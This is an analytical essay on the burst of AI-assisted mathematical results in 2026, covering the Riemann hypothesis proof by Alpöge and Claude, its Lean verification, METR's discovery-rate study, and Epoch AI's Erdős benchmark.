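The Riemann zeta function equals zero at infinitely many points in the complex plane whose real part is between 0 and 1. These zeros determine how the prime numbers are distributed. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that all of them lie on the critical line, where the real part is ½.

| Date in 2026 | What was known about the zeros | Source of the result |
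|---|---|---|
| Start of August | At least 41.6% are on the line | Mathematicians, over several decades |
| 3–4 August | At least half are on the line | Claude |
| 10 August (announced) | At least 67.2% are on the line | Claude |
| 6 October (released) | "Quasi-Riemann hypothesis" | OpenAI's internal model |
| 20 November (released) | All are on the line | Alpöge and Claude |

The August result began when Jarred Sumner, the creator of Bun, asked Claude to attempt the hypothesis itself. None of Claude's first 650 ideas worked. In a second session, according to Anthropic, Claude coordinated about 60 copies of itself for a day and a half, with little input from Sumner beyond encouragement. The two sessions produced 31 million tokens.

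Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* (2026) follows one of these copies for three and a half hours. The copy's assignment was to use a particular idea to limit the number of zeros off the line. That idea failed, but the copy reached the bound of one half by using the same mathematical object in an unplanned way.

The final bound came from combining existing work. In 1973 Hugh Montgomery derived results about the zeros by assuming the Riemann hypothesis. In *More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function*, Claude replaced that assumption with an inequality that allows for zeros off the critical line. Two Anthropic mathematicians and two outside experts examined the paper, and Claude helped produce a Lean proof.

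Neither Anthropic nor James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, expected these techniques to lead to the full hypothesis. Howlett explains in *No, AI didn’t just solve the thorniest problem in math* that even a proof for "100%" of the zeros would not have proved the hypothesis, because infinitely many exceptions can still make up 0% of an infinite set. Square numbers, for example, make up 0% of the whole numbers in this sense.

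October's result approached the problem differently, through the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. This hypothesis usually says that every zero stays at least some fixed distance from the edge of the strip where the real part is 1. Earlier theorems could not rule out zeros arbitrarily close to that edge. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said a human who proved the hypothesis would get "an instant Fields Medal", according to The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026).

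Alpöge traces the full proof to Stepanov's argument for an easier version of the hypothesis, in which functions replace whole numbers. He recognised an argument in one of OpenAI's October papers as Stepanov's without a key ingredient, multiplicity, which roughly means counting the same zero several times. Alpöge steered the work towards a setting where something similar might be possible for whole numbers, and Claude found how to build up the missing multiplicity. Much of that part was outside Alpöge's expertise. His timeline runs from the release of OpenAI's papers on 6 October to 16 November.

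### A jump or a steep slope

The figures 41.6%, 67.2% and 100% do not measure progress towards the proof, though they look like points on a rising curve. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis cannot be plotted on that curve because it concerns how far zeros can be from the line rather than how many are on it. No one could have predicted the November result by extrapolating from the August percentage.

Dates give a better comparison. After decades of small improvements, the subject had three major advances in about 100 days, from models at two companies, which is a large change in the rate of published results. The final step looks like a jump partly because an incomplete proof leaves a problem open. The Riemann hypothesis would still have been open on 10 November even if most of a proof had existed by then.

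It is much less clear whether Claude's own mathematical ability jumped between August and November, because the two attempts differed in at least three ways. The November attempt had an expert guide with a plan, whereas Sumner is not a mathematician. It could also build on OpenAI's new argument, which did not exist in August. Anthropic may also have used a better model or much more computation. Giving the August model the October papers and the same guide would separate these differences, at least roughly.

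The sequence therefore fits rapid but gradual progress in which each result made the next one easier, though it does not rule out a sudden jump in ability. Forecasts offer little help in deciding between the two, since forecasters on Metaculus had put the date around 2035 just before the announcement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that many of those forecasts were probably out of date. Claude, asked about a 40-day window, had given a 0.05% chance.

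### What the Lean proofs confirm

Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, without a readable paper. Mathematicians might once have needed years to decide whether such an argument was correct. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified this one the day after its release.

The certification answers four questions set out a week earlier in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean:

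1. Does the Lean statement match the theorem that people care about? The Riemann hypothesis was already part of Mathlib, Lean's main library, where experts had checked the wording.
2. Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled it and got the same result.
3. Does the code prove that statement? Two independent tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's version and found them identical.
4. Is the proof valid? Several checkers accepted it, including two that come with their own proofs that they cannot accept a false one.

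The last safeguard matters because Lean itself had a bug in 2026 that could have let a false proof through. One independent checker checked the whole proof in only 28 minutes, according to *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026).

The first question causes the most trouble in other cases. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem which says that *a<sup>n</sup>* + *b<sup>n</sup>* never equals *c<sup>n</sup>* for natural numbers when *n* is at least 3. It looks right but is false in Lean, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. For some theorems, a person would have to read thousands of lines of definitions to confirm the statement.

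About 45% of OpenAI's October papers came with Lean code. Xena counts 290 theorems with such code and finds that for around 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. For instance, one paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary, and OpenAI had not claimed that it covered more.

None of the three withdrawn papers had Lean code, which is weak evidence that Lean filters out errors. Since 55% of the papers had no Lean code, three unrelated errors would all fall among them about one time in six even if withdrawals had nothing to do with Lean. The three papers were also withdrawn over a sign error, so they may count as only one mistake.

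*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page guide, written with three AI systems, for people who want to know why the theorem is true. As of 22 November, it reduced the hypothesis to thirteen statements in classical language but proved none of them outright, relying on the Lean code for what it left unproved. Martin Bridson, president of the Clay Institute, expects the journey to real understanding to be "long and difficult", according to ABC News' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026).

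### METR's study of discovery rates

A list of famous results does not show whether discovery as a whole became faster. In August 2026 METR collected counts of discoveries over time, treating January 2026 as the most likely date for AI to have made a visible difference. It found that discovery had sped up sharply for software vulnerabilities and somewhat in mathematics, but not clearly in optimisation.

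The first three columns of this table come from METR, and the last converts each partial year to a yearly rate.

| Software | Vulnerabilities in 2025 | In 2026 | Yearly rate compared with 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8.3 times |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 10.9 times |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times |

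METR could link only part of this growth to AI. AI, or a company that uses it to find flaws, appears in the credits for 42% of the cURL vulnerabilities but only 1.3% of Microsoft's. Many people may have used AI without mentioning it. The number of flaws that attackers are known to exploit grew far more slowly. In one database, it rose by 10% over six months, while all reported vulnerabilities rose by 45%. Attackers can begin exploiting a flaw years after it is discovered, so the slower growth does not show that the new flaws are unimportant.

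Mathematical discoveries are harder to count. Combinatorics preprints roughly doubled, from 377 in January to 743 in July, but a preprint may contain no real discovery. Famous lists of problems avoid this difficulty because experts chose the problems in advance, but the lists are too short. Mathematicians had solved only one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in 26 years, so METR had no rate to compare with.

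Ben Green's list is one of the better baselines. At the earlier pace of just under two solutions a year, we would expect about 1.2 in the first seven and a half months of 2026. METR found three, one of them without credit to AI. If solutions arrive at random at the old rate, a period of that length would have three or more about 11% of the time. This is some evidence of acceleration, but far from proof.

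Enough Erdős problems have been solved to look for a trend, but the dates of the solutions are unreliable. METR used the publication year of the paper cited for each solution, although Bloom, who catalogues the problems, warns against this. The number of problems solved per year rises in 2026, along with the number of solutions credited to AI. It also rises in 2024, which METR cannot explain. Bloom's catalogue began in 2023 and may have drawn people to problems nobody had been working on.

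The optimisation results are the most surprising, because all seven series have exact scores. The chess program Stockfish kept gaining about 50 rating points a year. People still set every record for the theoretical number of steps needed to multiply large matrices. AI made five contributions to a public contest for training a small language model quickly, but they account for little of the total improvement. METR suggests that companies may be keeping their best optimisations secret.

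METR's study ended before most of the year's major results. Two Millennium Prize problems have since been solved, which strengthens the case for acceleration in mathematics. The theory of algorithms has also advanced, on 3-SAT and other problems. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) mentions a method in the October papers for the Fourier transform, one of the most widely used calculations in computing, that takes time proportional to *n*(log *n*)<sup>0.9999999999999</sup> instead of *n* log *n*. Aaronson expects no practical use for it soon. Such a result can be a real theoretical discovery without changing any of METR's speed records.

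### Steady improvement across a threshold

A steadily improving model can produce a burst of solutions if most open problems are just beyond its reach. Suppose the difficulty of 4,000 problems follows a bell curve, and every two months the model's ability rises by half a standard deviation, a unit of the curve's width:

| Months | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability compared with the average problem | −3 | −2.5 | −2 | −1.5 | −1 |
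| Problems within reach | 5 | 25 | 91 | 267 | 635 |

Ability rises at a constant rate, but more than 500 of the 635 problems come within reach in the last four months. This could explain much of the change from a few Erdős problems solved in January to hundreds of results in October.

Epoch AI's Erdős benchmark provides the best evidence on individual models. Bloom chose 68 unsolved problems that he considered important and difficult, and each model got one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300. Solutions had to be valid Lean proofs. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, while two earlier OpenAI models and two versions of Claude Fable solved none.

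Two successes against zero could easily be luck, but Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, often with larger budgets:

| Problem | Astra's successes | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 attempts | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| All the others | 0 of 172 | – |

Astra solved problems 74 and 126 on every attempt, each time for less than $300. The four other models failed all eight of their combined attempts at these problems. So Astra was clearly better on both, though perhaps only at writing the solution in Lean. Mowshowitz had written in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that nobody knew how big a jump Astra was. The results show a jump between models on these two problems, but a modest gain in general ability could explain it if that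 gain happened to be enough to solve both.

A threshold also helps explain why rival companies reached the same results so close together. OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October, and both found weaknesses in cryptography. Companies with similarly capable models should become able to solve a given problem at about the same time. Rivalry may be another reason, since each company has a motive to try whatever the other seems to be working on.

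The Riemann hypothesis fits the threshold explanation less well. If problems were solved in order of their difficulty for people, it would have been among the last, but it was solved when OpenAI's model had made progress on fewer than a tenth of the problems it tried. Either difficulty for AI must differ greatly from difficulty for people, or expert guidance and effort must have compensated for the problem's difficulty. A threshold also does not explain why METR saw no acceleration in optimisation, where small improvements count.

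### Larger budgets

More spending helped in some cases. The three extra problems that Astra solved in Epoch AI's later attempts all cost more than $300, so the original budget would have cut those attempts short. But Epoch AI spent over $220,000 in total, about eleven times the cost of the benchmark run, and the number of solved problems rose only from two to five. At that level of ability, most of the 68 problems seem to have been out of reach at any budget Epoch AI tried.

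The October results were also cheap. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that each took $100 to $1,000 of computation. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, all 4,000 attempts would have cost $0.4 million to $4 million, or about $1,100 to $11,000 per result. A company like OpenAI could have afforded that years earlier, so a lack of money alone does not explain why the results didn't come sooner.

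Budgets may matter more for the most famous problems. Buckmaster and Alpöge allege a cost of $15 million for Navier–Stokes, which would be thousands of times the cost of a typical October result. For software vulnerabilities, METR thinks heavy spending could explain much of the growth. In April Anthropic offered up to $100 million of credits for finding and fixing such vulnerabilities.

### Machine-checked proof as a filter

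Lean is more than a decade old, so it does not explain why the results came in 2026. The change was that models learned to write very long Lean proofs. In September, Xena's *FLT* (2026) reported that an internal Anthropic model had formalised the known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the last item on a list of 100 theorems that people had been working through for 20 years. The Lean proof is 13 million lines long, compared with 1.2 million for the unit distance result.

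This ability explains how mathematicians could accept the Riemann proof within a day, before anyone understood it. It may also help with discovery by picking out the rare correct attempt. But checking cannot have been necessary for every result, because mathematicians could read the unit distance proof, and Leech and colleagues count complete Lean proofs for only 42% of the October results.

Easy checking also affects which achievements become visible. *FrontierMath* reports that when Epoch AI collected open problems with solutions that a program could verify, it found the most in combinatorics and number theory. An AI system equally good at every field would still appear strongest in these two. Progress in METR's optimisation series did not speed up even though programs mark the work instantly, which is a serious objection to any explanation based on checking alone.

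### The choice of problems

Published successes can make a model look far more capable than it is on an average attempt. OpenAI reported ten results in August but did not disclose how many problems it had tried. A model that succeeds 9.3% of the time needs about 108 attempts to get ten results and 4,000 to get 372. More attempts alone could therefore explain the 37-fold increase in results between August and October, without any change in the model.

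Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* calls the missing figure a "denominator", and the available denominators give quite different rates:

| Set of problems | Solved or advanced | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Bloom's 68, with $300 each | 2 | 3% |
| Bloom's 68, with repeated attempts and larger budgets | 5 | 7% |
| OpenAI's 4,000 | 372 | 9% |
| OpenAI's earlier announcement | Not stated | 45% |

The last rate, which Leech and colleagues mention for comparison, presumably refers to a different set of problems. Even OpenAI's 9% includes partial progress, while Epoch AI's figures include only full solutions in Lean. These rates therefore cannot show a trend.

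Selection is a poor explanation for the solution of the Riemann hypothesis. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that companies might have picked and solved other famous problems because they happened to suit AI, but that people had named this one in advance for decades as a warning sign. The argument is sound but limited, because people had also named other problems. Two of the six Millennium Prize problems that were open in January were solved during the year. If each had only a 9% chance of being solved, like a typical problem in OpenAI's set, the chance of two or more being solved would have been about one in ten. Since they are supposed to be much harder than typical problems, companies probably put unusual effort into them.

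### Release in batches

OpenAI published its 372 results on a single day, 66 days after the August batch. If the model had found them at an even rate over that period, and OpenAI had published each one immediately, about 40 would have appeared each week. That rate would still have been extraordinary, but progress would have looked fast and steady rather than sudden.

Announcements of individual results were also delayed for reasons unrelated to mathematics. Alpöge had the Riemann proof late on Sunday 15 November, but Anthropic was about to list its shares, and the announcement came on Friday, the day after trading began. Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government about the cryptographic weaknesses before telling the public.

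Publication delays of days or weeks explain the most sudden jumps in the record, but not how much changed between January and December. Plus Maths' *AI versus mathematics?* dates the turning point to mid-May, well before OpenAI began to publish in batches. Publication dates also reveal little about whether AI has begun to develop new theory, which may matter more. In July Epoch AI judged that even the best AI results had applied known techniques, and that developing new theory to solve a problem would be a significant step forward. The Riemann proof may contain such theory, but mathematicians will have to understand the proof before they can say.
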